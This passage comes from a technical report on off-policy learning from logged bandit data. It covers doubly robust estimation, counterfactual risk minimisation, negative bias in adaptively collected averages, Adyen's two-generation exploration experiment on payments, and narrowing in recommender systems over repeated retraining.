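where r̂ is the model's prediction and p̂ the recorded or estimated propensity. In the example with two customer types, the type-blind prediction for B is 0.88. The average correction is +0.02 for type 1 and −0.38 for type 2, so the estimate for "always B" becomes 0.88 − 0.18 = 0.70.

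Let Δ be the prediction error, r̂ − m, and let δ = 1 − p/p̂ be the relative error in the propensity. The size of the bias is then

- |E[Δ]| for the reward model alone,
- |E[mδ]| for propensity weighting alone,
- |E[Δδ]| for the doubly robust estimate.

Suppose the model predicts 70% for D instead of 60%, and the estimated propensity is 0.0125 instead of 0.01. Then Δ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. The reward model alone is off by 0.10 and propensity weighting by 0.12, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02, the product of Δ and δ. The doubly robust estimate is therefore right on average if either the reward model or the propensity is correct. If both have large errors, it can be worse than one of the simpler methods.

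The variance still depends on the propensities. For "always D", even a perfect reward model would give about the same standard errors as self-normalisation, because the remaining variance comes from randomness in D's own results, which only more rows for D can reduce.

To train a policy this way, engineers estimate a reward for every action in every row. Each estimate is the model's prediction, plus the correction if the action was the logged one. These estimates become the training targets, which can be extreme. If the model predicts 50% for D and D's propensity is 0.01, the target is 50.5 after a success and −49.5 after a failure.

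Dudík and colleagues tested the estimates on nine classification datasets with 4 to 26 labels and revealed the result for only one randomly chosen label per row. The reward model alone was much more biased than the other methods, and the doubly robust estimate had a lower overall error than propensity weighting. Because they chose the labels uniformly, the propensities were exact and the weights were constant, so the test doesn't show how the methods handle very uneven logs.

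### Counterfactual risk minimisation

The methods so far rank policies by their estimated value, however uncertain it is. Counterfactual risk minimisation subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, Swaminathan and Joachims choose the policy that maximises

(1/n) Σ uᵢ − λ√(Var(u)/n), where uᵢ = rᵢ min{M, wᵢ}.

The square root is the standard error of the clipped estimate, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They derive this objective from a bound on how far a policy's true performance can fall short of its estimate. Their algorithm, POEM, generalised substantially better than existing methods in their tests on several multi-label classification datasets.

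In the epsilon-greedy log, setting λ to 1 reduces the chance of wrongly choosing "always B" from about 25% to 5%. It also makes choosing B less likely when B is the better action. If B succeeded 92% of the time, the unpenalised objective would choose it in about 74% of logs, and the penalised one in about 38%. The penalty favours policies that resemble the logging policy, so it protects against estimates that are high by chance but makes it harder to adopt an action with little data.

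*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) applies a similar penalty in each round of data collection, which limits updates more where the data cover a policy poorly.

### Why averages from adaptive logs are too low

Even the ordinary average of an action's results can be biased if earlier results influenced how often the system tried that action. The two actions from earlier succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the system tries each once, then uses the third trial on the one with the better result, or on the first action if they tie.

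| First action | Second action | Probability | Third trial goes to | Expected average for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Either result | 0.6 | First action | (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.2 | First action | (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.2 | Second action | 0 |

The first action's expected average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.54, which is below its true rate of 0.6. The second action's is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Both are too low because the system may stop trying an action after an unlucky start, leaving its low average in place, while further trials after a lucky start pull the average back towards the true rate.

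Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that each action's average observed result is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean if the collection rule meets two conditions. First, raising an action's average must never make the system less likely to choose it. Second, when the system doesn't choose an action, that action's past results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and common upper-confidence-bound rules satisfy both conditions.

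Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express the bias exactly as

−Cov(average, number of trials)/E[number of trials].

They also show that the bias can be upward when analysts choose what to report. If an analyst stops an experiment at the first success of an action that succeeds half the time, the action's observed success rate is 0.69 in expectation. Picking the action with the highest average has a similar effect. A retrained model can thus underestimate most actions while overestimating the one it ranks first.

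The bias is often small in a large log. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates it for UCB1 and related rules. It is negligible for a single best action and small compared with the standard error for clearly worse ones. It matters most when several actions tie for best, because small differences in luck then shift many trials from one to another. For two tied actions with 50% success rates and 100,000 decisions, the paper's formula gives a bias of about −0.0002, or a tenth of the standard error. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret.

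A system that retrains in batches has no such bias within a generation, because its rule for choosing actions stays fixed. The bias can appear when engineers pool data from several generations. Weighting each row using the propensity that applied when it was logged removes the bias, provided that every action always had some chance of being chosen. This weighting adds noise, which some newer methods reduce by also giving certain periods more weight than others. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) shows in a simulation with steadily rising rewards that weighting periods unequally can itself introduce bias.

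### A causal correction for recommenders

Ordinary propensity weighting fails in many recommender systems because they never show the same item to a user twice, so the probability of repeating a recommendation is zero. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) propose a correction for this case, called CAFL, in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. CAFL assumes that past ratings affect new recommendations only through the model's current estimates of users' preferences. The probability of each recommendation given those estimates is known, so the method can use it to weight each rating when training almost any model that minimises a loss.

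If the system makes one recommendation at a time, the weight of the rating from step s, after t steps, is

N/(N − s) × [t − s + (N − t)/((N − s + 1)P)],

where N is the number of user and item pairs and P the probability of that recommendation. Under uniform choice P is 1/(N − s + 1), and every rating gets the same weight. The term t − s makes up for the later steps in which the system could not repeat the recommendation. It also keeps the weights from varying too much. With N at 1,000, s at 100 and t at 500, a rating with ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of 500, and one with a tenth of it gets 6,000. Ordinary propensity weights would differ by a factor of 100 instead of 12.

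The correction assumes that preferences stay constant, that one recommendation doesn't affect the ratings of others made at the same time, and that every user-item pair could have been selected at some point. Krauth and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, measuring errors on randomly chosen ratings.

| Training method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.001 |
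| Weighting by inverse popularity | 1.990 |
| Poisson factorisation, a different rating model | 1.945 |
| An earlier propensity correction | 1.896 |
| CAFL | 1.818 |

CAFL reduced the error by 9% compared with no correction. The simulated log was fairly easy to correct, though, because each user's 100 top-ranked items were only ten times as likely to appear as the others. With a greedy recommender, most user-item pairs would have no chance of appearing. In two other simulated environments, CAFL again beat the uncorrected model, but a model trained on uniformly chosen pairs usually beat both. CAFL made different users' recommendations less alike in one of these environments and more alike in the other.

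Few studies test bias corrections over repeated retraining. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a bias correction in a live system or in a simulation with model updates.

### Retraining after every deployment

Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, designed a method for systems that retrain on their whole log after each deployment. Each row keeps the propensity from its own generation, and a smooth function replaces clipping. Instead of πr/p, a row contributes

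(π/λ) log(1 + λr/p).

With λ at 0.01, each success on D contributes 69 instead of 100 to the estimate for "always D" under epsilon-greedy, and 195 instead of 604 under inverse-gap weighting. Large weights shrink most, and small ones barely change. The objective also penalizes moving far from the initial policy. The theory requires each policy to give the best action a minimum probability but doesn't require coverage of every action.

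They tested the method on two image datasets, MNIST with 10 labels and CIFAR-100 with 100. Choosing the correct label succeeded 80% of the time, and choosing any other label succeeded 20% of the time. Every run started by choosing labels uniformly at random and had the same total number of decisions, split equally between deployments. The table shows the final success rates for an improved version of the method.

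| Deployments | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 78.9% | 55.8% |

Uniform choice on CIFAR-100 succeeds 20.6% of the time, and a single round of training on a uniform log barely improved on that because only one row in a hundred showed the correct label. Later deployments concentrated on promising labels and collected more useful rows. With 10 labels, the uniform log was already informative, and the benefit of repeated deployment levelled off after ten rounds. The simulated rewards never changed, so the test doesn't show whether this narrower exploration would detect an improvement in an action it rarely tries.

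With very many actions, estimating a policy's value more precisely may not lead to a better policy. Aouali argues that the main difficulty is then finding the policy with the highest estimated value. Simpler objectives based on a weighted log-likelihood are easier to optimise, and they consistently outperformed sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

### Which method suits which log

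| The log | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the features behind each choice and enough rows for every needed pair | Unweighted fit with a flexible model | The standard error for the pairs with the fewest rows |
| Has reliable propensities, but the model must stay simple | Weighted fit | The effective sample size, and whether a missing feature would help more |
| Lacks a feature that influenced the choices, but has the original propensities | Weighted fit or doubly robust estimation | That nobody has replaced the propensities with estimates from the stored features |
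| Has reliable propensities and few rows for some actions | Doubly robust estimation | That the reward model comes from different rows |
| Has very uneven propensities, and engineers are searching over many policies | Counterfactual risk minimisation or logarithmic smoothing | Whether the penalty is blocking a promising action |
| Covers several generations | Each row's own propensity, or the average across logging policies | Whether rewards have changed over time |
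| Comes from a recommender that never repeats an item | CAFL | That every pair had some chance of selection |
| Has no rows for a needed pair | New exploration, or an explicit assumption that the pair resembles others | The prediction against new data before wide use |

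## A payment processor's results over two generations of models

Non-uniform exploration loses fewer successes than uniform exploration, but it may leave a worse log for training the next model. Vangara and Egg measured both effects on live payments at Adyen, in a study released in 2024 and presented at a workshop in August 2025. SquareCB, the inverse-gap weighting algorithm described earlier, raised the share of successful payments by 0.1% compared with epsilon-greedy. But a model trained on SquareCB's log then did 0.2% worse than one trained on epsilon-greedy's log. If both effects persist and add up, a company that switched to SquareCB and retrained on its own log would do about 0.1% worse overall.

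### The live test

Adyen had already worked with contextual bandits, as van Rooijen's *Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows. For the new study, Vangara and Egg used the 180 million payments described earlier, which Adyen had logged over 30 days. The system's model was an XGBoost classifier with 1,000 trees up to ten levels deep. Adyen trained it without weighting the examples and retrained it every seven days.

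Each exploration rule received 5% of live payments for one to four weeks. Epsilon-greedy ran with ε at 1%, 4% and 6%, and SquareCB ran with values of γ between 1,000 and 50,000.

The test left out Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules because, according to Vangara and Egg, they "lack support for both contextual information and non-uniform exploration". This is wrong, since both kinds of rule explore non-uniformly, as a table in the same paper shows, and both have versions that use context. LinUCB is a contextual upper-confidence-bound rule, and Thompson sampling can draw a whole reward model from its posterior distribution and take the action with the highest predicted reward, as Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) explain in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. A better reason for leaving these rules out is that many versions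 need restrictive assumptions or heavy computation. The experiment compares SquareCB only with uniform exploration, so it can't show that SquareCB is the best non-uniform rule for payments.

### First-generation results

The best SquareCB variant beat the epsilon-greedy baseline by 0.1% over four weeks, which Vangara and Egg estimate would add 9 million successful payments a year. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 180 million payments were all of the eligible traffic, each variant received about 8.4 million in four weeks, and the difference between two success rates would have a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points.

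They also measured each variant's effective exploration rate:

| Variant | Effective exploration rate |
|---|---|
| SquareCB, γ = 1,000 | 13.0% |
| SquareCB, γ = 4,000 | 6.5% |
| SquareCB, γ = 7,000 | 4.6% |
| SquareCB, γ = 10,000 | 3.6% |
| SquareCB, γ = 50,000 | 1.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 6% | 3.4% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4% | 2.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 1% | 0.7% |

Vangara and Egg had expected SquareCB to explore less than epsilon-greedy, but even its greediest variant explored more than epsilon-greedy at 1%. However, engineers set γ and ε separately, and can make either rule explore more than the other. In the most informative comparison, SquareCB with γ at 10,000 did better than epsilon-greedy at 6% while exploring about equally often.

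Two of the epsilon-greedy rates are lower than they should be. With a median of four available actions, at least half of payments have four or more, and the rest have at least two. The effective rate should therefore be at least 62.5% of ε, or 3.75% when ε is 6% and 2.5% when ε is 4%. The tested payments may have had fewer available actions than usual, or something may have overridden some of the random choices.

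SquareCB's log was slightly more diverse, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39265 compared with 0.39742 for epsilon-greedy. The difference came from payments with many available actions and almost disappeared for payments with two. Both coefficients are far below the 0.72 of the epsilon-greedy log in the running example, probably because different payments at Adyen have different best actions. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects the greedy choices and is a poor measure of how well exploration covered the alternatives.

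### Why explored payments did better and the others did worse

SquareCB's success rate was 11% higher than epsilon-greedy's on explored payments and 0.33% lower on the rest. These figures are consistent with the overall gain of 0.1% if all three are percentage points and both systems explored about 3.8% of payments.

Vangara and Egg attribute the 0.33% loss partly to errors in the model and partly to SquareCB exploring different kinds of payments. The choice of payments alone could produce both figures, even if the model made no errors. Suppose half of all payments are easy, with one action that succeeds 98% of the time and three that succeed 97% of the time. The other half are hard, with one action that succeeds 82% of the time and three that succeed 62% of the time. The model predicts these rates correctly.

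| | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4% | Inverse-gap weighting, γ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective exploration rate | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Success rate on explored payments | 79.5% | 95.2% |
| Success rate on other payments | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Success rate on all payments | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Explored easy payments per 100,000 decisions | 1,500 | 2,778 |
| Explored hard payments per 100,000 decisions | 1,500 | 149 |

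Inverse-gap weighting explores mostly on easy payments because their actions have similar success rates. Exploration therefore looks very successful, and the remaining payments include a slightly larger share of hard ones. The success rate on those remaining payments falls by 0.2 points even though both systems make identical greedy choices. So neither the 11% gain nor the 0.33% loss measures SquareCB's effect on a given payment, but the overall gain does if Adyen assigned payments to the variants at random.

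### The second generation

Vangara and Egg then trained one model on data from each rule and ran both models under epsilon-greedy, so any difference in performance had to come from the training data. The model trained on SquareCB's data performed 0.2% worse.

They report that successes made up 93.5% of SquareCB's data and 87.4% of epsilon-greedy's, and they blame the loss on this imbalance. They think a model needs failures to learn which actions are bad. SquareCB chooses better actions when it explores, so it logs fewer failures and the next model learns less. If they are right, policies that explore with better actions would systematically produce worse training data.

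In the 2024 version of the paper, Vangara and Egg suggest that a system which retrains only on recent data forgets its old failures, which they call the "Goldfish Effect". The resulting weaker model would explore more, which would put failures back in the log and improve the next model. This would create a cycle over many generations, but the experiment covered only two.

### Which payments the percentages describe

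The two percentages are six points apart, but the systems' overall success rates differed by only 0.1%, so the percentages can't describe everything the systems logged side by side. Exploration is also too rare to create a six-point gap. If a system explores 3.6% of payments, raising their success rate by 11 points adds only 0.4 points to the overall rate. Even turning every explored payment from a failure into a success would add only 3.6 points.

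The percentages may describe explored payments alone. A success rate of 93.5% is plausible for those, since SquareCB may explore mainly easy payments. The rise of 6.1 points doesn't match the 11% improvement on explored payments, but the figures may come from different variants. If the percentages do cover only explored payments, the imbalance explanation is much weaker. With 3.5% of payments explored, the success rate of the whole log would rise by only about 0.2 points, so the model would have nearly as many failures to learn from as before.

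The two logs may also have come from different weeks, merchants or countries. The payments themselves would then differ, and the 0.2% loss might have nothing to do with exploration.

Even a real six-point shift would probably do little harm on its own, for the reasons given in the previous section. Fewer failures could still make the trees somewhat coarser, because XGBoost is less likely to split a group of rows when the sum of p(1 − p) over the group is small, where p is the predicted success rate. That sum would fall by about 45%, but with millions of rows the effect is likely to be slight.

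### The case for lost coverage

Vangara and Egg offer a second explanation, which fits their results better. Epsilon-greedy explores evenly across contexts and actions, while SquareCB concentrates on close alternatives and on payments with many available actions. In the example above, the choice of action matters most for the hard payments, and inverse-gap weighting explores only a tenth as many of them.

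Payments with few actions also lose coverage under SquareCB. If every alternative has a predicted success rate 0.02 below the best action's, SquareCB with γ at 10,000 explores on 0.5% of payments with two actions and 5.2% of payments with twelve. Epsilon-greedy at 6% explores on 3% and 5.5%, respectively.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show in a simulation how thin coverage can damage the next model. They used the same inverse-gap formula and retrained in batches, each twice as long as the last. The context is a number x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always has an average reward of 0.5. The model is a straight line for each action, so it can't represent action 1's sudden jump. The system then alternates between good and bad generations:

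1. If the log covers action 1 for all values of x, the best-fitting line is 0.5 + 1.5(x − 0.5). It crosses 0.5 at exactly the right place, so the system makes the right choice for every x.
2. The system now takes action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where its average reward is 1.
3. The next model sees mostly those rows and fits a nearly flat line close to 1. The system takes action 1 everywhere and loses about 0.25 per decision on average.
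4. These mistakes produce rows for action 1 at low values of x, so the following model is good again.

Averaged over 50 simulations, regret per decision fell at first and then rose again.

The example supports the coverage explanation, but epsilon-greedy would not necessarily have avoided the problem. After a good generation with ε at 4%, only 2% of action 1's rows would have x below 0.5. An unweighted line fitted to them would still predict a reward of 0.70 at x = 0, so the next system would again take action 1 everywhere. Uniform exploration starts to help only when ε is above about 8%. Weighting the rows by inverse propensity would recover the correct line at any ε above zero, given enough data.

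Boosted trees are much more flexible than straight lines, so the damage at Adyen should be smaller, but some evidence suggests that the company's reward model was still unreliable. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared offline estimates with a year of A/B tests. Estimates from a boosted reward model correlated negatively with the live results, and doubly robust estimates had a correlation near zero. Propensity weighting, applied to payments that epsilon-greedy had explored uniformly, had a correlation above 0.8 in every week. This doesn't prove that the second-generation model failed for the same reason, because a model can rank whole policies badly and still choose well for most individual payments. But it casts doubt on the assumption that an unweighted fit recovered the true success rates.

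### What the comparison leaves open

Unequal exploration could also explain the result. Vangara and Egg do not state which values of ε and γ produced the training data. If the logs came from epsilon-greedy with ε at 6% and SquareCB with γ at 50,000, epsilon-greedy explored 34,000 of every million payments and SquareCB explored 12,000. The model trained on SquareCB's data might then do worse simply because it had fewer exploratory rows. With γ at 1,000, SquareCB would have explored more payments than epsilon-greedy.

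Training adds some randomness, since each tree used a random 80% of the rows and features. Vangara and Egg compare only one pair of second-generation models. A confidence interval based on millions of payments shows that these two models differ, but the difference might be larger or smaller for another pair trained on the same logs.

They did not try a propensity-weighted fit either, although they name counterfactual risk minimisation as their next step. Adyen's older logs lacked action probabilities, according to Egg, who had to reconstruct them for the uniformly explored payments. SquareCB computes a probability for every action, so the system could have stored these probabilities.

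Weighted training with boosted trees was already possible. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (London, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which each new tree increases the propensity-weighted estimate of the policy's reward instead of reducing the prediction error. On three of four labelled datasets converted into bandit problems, it beat boosted models trained to predict rewards. On Scene, an image dataset, one version had an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for XGBoost. On the fourth, a text dataset, XGBoost won by 0.77 to 0.74. At Adyen, SquareCB's very small propensities would produce very large weights, so a weighted model might do badly even if poor coverage caused the original loss.

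An experiment by Swaminathan and Joachims also suggests that better policies don't necessarily make the data worse for their successors. They trained the logging policy on between 1% and 100% of a labelled dataset and applied their propensity-weighted method, POEM, to its log. The new policy was consistently at least as good as the logging policy, however good that was. The experiment used one small dataset with known propensities and did not vary how the logging policy explored.

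No replication of the two-generation comparison appears to have been published by late 2026. The Pinterest study described earlier is the closest evidence from a live system, but it compared training with and without exploration data, not uniform with non-uniform exploration.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Adyen could run both rules over the same weeks on randomly assigned payments, with equal effective exploration rates and separate logs. Engineers could then alter the logs so that only the number of failures or only the coverage changes. To test imbalance, they would randomly delete 52% of the failures from the epsilon-greedy log, raising its success rate from 87.4% to 93.5%. This roughly doubles every action's odds of success but leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so any loss must come from having fewer failures to learn from.

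To test the effect of coverage, they would keep each explored row in the epsilon-greedy log with a probability proportional to the one SquareCB would have given its action. The control would keep the same number of explored rows, chosen at random. All the resulting models would run under the same epsilon-greedy rule.

| Comparison | If a shortage of failures is to blame | If lost coverage is to blame |
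|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy log without 52% of its failures, against the full log | Clearly worse | About the same |
| Explored rows kept in SquareCB's proportions, against the same number kept at random | About the same | Clearly worse |
| SquareCB log with a small share of uniform exploration added, against the plain SquareCB log | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

Adding a propensity-weighted model would be useful, but it could not separate the two explanations. It gives more weight to rarely chosen actions, which also tend to fail more often, so it would correct both problems at once.

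The experiment would need little traffic. If payments are independent, about 720,000 per model are enough for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to equal four standard errors. If each model handled 5% of the six million daily payments, that would take less than three days. Payments from the same merchant tend to succeed or fail together, so the experiment would actually need more payments than this. Engineers would also need to train several models on each log to measure how much results vary between training runs.

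## Checking for narrowing over repeated retraining

Adyen's experiment covered two generations of models. Narrowing, a fall in the range of actions a system tries and learns about, may take dozens of generations to become visible. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simple mathematical models and from simulations.

### Two equally good items

Suppose a site has two equally good items and shows each in proportion to its past clicks, starting with one click each. The first new click makes the totals 2–1 or 1–2, with equal probability. The leader then gets the next click with probability 2/3. After two new clicks, the totals are 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability 1/3, and after any number of clicks, every possible split is equally likely. This process is called Pólya's urn. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that each item's share of clicks settles to a limit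 that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

There is thus a 20% chance that one of two identical items ends up with more than 90% of the clicks. The final split depends on early luck, because the first new click moves the leader's share from 50% to 67%, while the thousandth moves it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Now suppose the site chooses uniformly on a fraction ε of its decisions. If an item has a share s of past clicks, it gets the next click with probability

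ε/2 + (1 − ε)s.

Each click multiplies the expected gap between s and one half by 1 − ε/n, where n is the new total number of clicks. Over many clicks this gives approximately

gap after n clicks = gap after n₀ clicks × (n₀/n)^ε,

which is a special case of a formula that Franchini (2025) gives in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(1/ε) times as much data. The table assumes that one item has 75 of the first 100 clicks.

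| ε | Growth in data needed to halve the gap | Leader's expected share after 100,000 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never halves | 75.0% |
| 1% | About 10³⁰ times | 73.3% |
| 4% | 33.6 million times | 69.0% |
| 10% | 1,024 times | 62.5% |
| 50% | 4 times | 50.8% |

At ε = 4%, the site would need about 3.4 billion clicks to bring the leader's expected share down to 62.5%. The shares in a single run even out as slowly as the average does. *Boundary effect in competition processes* (2018) proves that when ε is below one half, the difference between the two click totals grows in proportion to n^(1−ε), so the gap between the shares shrinks only as n^(−ε).

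In *Friedman vs. Pólya* (2025), Alves and Rosales prove for a similar urn that any positive amount of balancing eventually brings the split to one half. They simulated up to 20 million draws, with a balancing step in 5% of them, and describe the convergence as very slow. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an engineer who has a few dozen generations of data.

Real differences in quality also take a long time to show. Suppose a system chooses between A and B from the running example in proportion to their past successes. A succeeds 90% of the time and B 88%, so A eventually gets almost every decision. But the ratio of A's successes to B's doubles only when A's successes grow by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. If the choice is instead between A and D, which succeeds 60% of the time, the ratio of their successes doubles each time A's successes grow eightfold.

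Many systems favour the leader more strongly than this. In a recommendation model Franchini discusses, an item's probability is proportional to its clicks raised to a power q. The clicks even out if q is below 1, but one item eventually gets all of them if q is above 1. With q = 2, uniform exploration makes the even split stable only if ε is at least one half. At ε = 4%, the shares settle at about 98% and 2%, and luck determines which item gets the 98%. Exploration still provides a little data on the less-clicked item, but the system needs a better way of using it.

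### A shorter window, or clicks per exposure

Early clicks have so much influence because they stay in the training data for every later model. If the system instead retrains after each generation on only that generation's clicks, with ε at 4%, the expected gap shrinks by 4% per generation and halves in 17 generations.

However, a short window replaces old random variation with new random variation. With 100 clicks per generation, the split keeps moving around one half, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With 10,000 clicks, the standard deviation is 1.8 points.

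Without exploration, a short window is risky because the split of clicks drifts until one item happens to get none in a whole generation, and the system never shows that item again. From an even split with 100 clicks per generation, this takes about 140 generations on average. Rarely clicked items disappear much sooner. An item expected to get three clicks in a window has about a 5% chance of getting none.

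*A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) describes an urn with a limited memory whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on early luck. But the urn's original balls never leave it, and they work like exploration. If each of two items has one permanent click and the system otherwise keeps only the last 48 clicks, it chooses exactly as it would with an exploration rate ε of 2/50, or 4%.

Dividing clicks by exposures is a more direct remedy. Suppose 10% of exposures lead to a click, and the site showed one item 7,500 times and the other 2,500 times. The first item has about 750 clicks and the second about 250, but both have a click rate of about 10%. If the site now shows items in proportion to their click rates, the next split will be even, give or take 1.7 percentage points. This removes in one retraining step an imbalance that 4% exploration would need billions of clicks to halve.

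*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) studied the same error in software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. More patrols in an area lead to more recorded incidents there, so the software can keep sending police back whatever the true crime rate. Changing the inputs stops this feedback loop and lets the software learn the true rates. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but can't remove it by themselves.

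A system that uses click rates still needs to explore. An item with no exposures has no click rate, and a system that always shows the item with the highest rate can get stuck showing a worse one, as described earlier. If two items were shown to different kinds of users, their overall click rates aren't comparable.

### What to measure in each generation

No single measure detects every kind of narrowing. The first three measures in the table need only a record of what each user chose or received, while the fourth needs logged propensities.

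| Measure | What a warning looks like | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient over all actions | It rises from one generation to the next | Many rare actions disappearing at once |
| Share of available actions never tried | It rises, with the number of decisions held constant | Actions tried once or twice, which is too few to learn from |
| Diversity per user and similarity between users | Users try fewer items, or their choices converge | Items that disappear for everyone |
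| Lowest propensity in each kind of case | It falls, or reaches zero | A model that makes poor use of the rows it gets |

For d actions chosen w₁, …, w_d times, with an average of w̄, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄).

The list needs to include actions the system never took. If a system takes two of its four actions 50 times each and never takes the others, the coefficient is 0.5. Leaving out the two zeros would reduce it to 0, the value for a system that takes all its actions equally often.

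The share of actions never tried depends on the number of decisions, so it needs a benchmark. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions over a catalogue of 10,000 items and explores uniformly at random in 4% of them (ε = 0.04). Exploration then picks each item 0.4 times on average and misses about 67% of the items. A high share of untried items in one generation is therefore normal for a large catalogue, and the warning sign is a rise over several generations. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) uses the complementary measure, catalogue coverage, which is the share of items that appear in at least one user's recommendations.

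Diversity per user and across users can move in opposite directions. For example, if four users each buy only a different favourite item, and a recommender then leads all of them to buy A and B equally often, each user goes from buying one item to two, while the number of different items bought across all users falls from four to two.

| | Different items per user | Different items bought by anyone | Average similarity between users |
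|---|---|---|---|
| Personal favourites | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone buys A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every user now has more variety, but half of the catalogue no longer has any buyers. Similarity is measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have bought divided by the number that at least one of them has bought. A recommender that instead split identical users into specialists would reduce each user's variety without leaving any item with no buyers.

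Falling propensities can be the earliest sign of narrowing, because they fall before an action disappears from the log. In the running example, inverse-gap weighting with γ at 2,000 gives D a propensity of 1/604, or about 166 rows per generation. If retraining lowered D's predicted success rate from 60% to 40%, its propensity would fall to 1/1,004, or about 100 rows. Unlike softmax, which has no useful lower limit, inverse-gap weighting keeps every propensity at or above 1/(K + γ), here 1/2,004, because the gap between two success rates is at most 1.

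Engineers can also set a propensity floor, such as the 0.5% suggested earlier. The floor has to be high enough to collect sufficient data on the smallest group of cases that matters. If a type of case makes up a tenth of 100,000 decisions, a 0.5% floor may yield only about 50 rows per action for that type.

### Simulations of the whole loop

Early simulations showed that repeated retraining could cause narrowing. In 2018 Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt used synthetic users to show that recommendations could make users' behaviour more alike without making them better off. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2019 how a feedback loop can narrow the set of items each user sees, and Mansoury and colleagues showed in 2020 how it can make popular items even more popular.

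A model's design can also limit what its successors learn. Ohsaka and Togashi studied recommenders that describe each user and each item by a list of numbers and multiply the two lists to predict interest. If each list contains a single number, the model can produce only two rankings of the items, one the reverse of the other. The researchers trained such models on half of each user's known preferences, let them recommend 50 items to every user, added the recommended items each user was known to like to the training data, and retrained. On a dataset of 41,140 songs, a model with 64 numbers per list collected most of its new data from a small proportion of the songs. Models with longer lists collected data on far more songs, and the difference grew over the first few rounds, so a test of the first model alone would have largely missed it.

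#### Online shopping and music

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers. The items are product categories, such as vitamins. The simulated customers shop on the same days as the real ones and buy the same number of items. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, a customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise the customer chooses from a mixture of 40% popular items, 40% familiar ones and 20% randomly chosen new ones. The recommender retrains every month on recent purchases.

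The study compared customers who never follow recommendations with customers who always do. Always following them reduced the average Gini coefficient of a customer's purchases by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, so individual customers' purchases became more even on average. Across all customers, purchases became more concentrated with most recommenders. Similarity between customers rose by as much as 110% with LightGCN, a recommender based on a graph of users and items, and fell by as much as 33% with NeuMF, a neural network.

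LightGCN's results show how both changes can happen at once. It recommended only the 20 most popular items, so customers who had mostly bought a few favourites began spreading their purchases over the same 20 items as everyone else. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, left collective diversity roughly unchanged.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders and 24 monthly retrainings. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the two years again suggested that recommendations make individuals' choices more diverse. But when they held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, the average individual Gini coefficient rose every month with every recommender. They conclude that comparing end points creates a false appearance of greater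 individual diversity.

That conclusion goes further than the results support. The individual coefficient rose at every simulated adoption rate, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is the model of independent choice, which draws 40% of its candidates from items the user already buys.

The measure itself may be another. It counts a user's purchases to date and leaves out items the user has never bought. Suppose a customer always has a 60% chance of buying coffee and a 10% chance of buying each of four other items. The customer's Gini coefficient is 0 after buying two different items once each, and it approaches 0.4 as purchases accumulate, although the customer's habits never change. Trying something new can also raise the coefficient. A customer who has bought two items ten times each scores 0, and buying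 a third item once raises the score to 0.29. Counting the different items bought per month would avoid both problems.

The collective results don't have this weakness, since that coefficient covers the whole catalogue. With SpectralCF, another graph-based recommender, the coefficient on the Amazon data was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm, where users' tastes overlap much less, following recommendations made little difference to it.

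#### Restaurants in four cities

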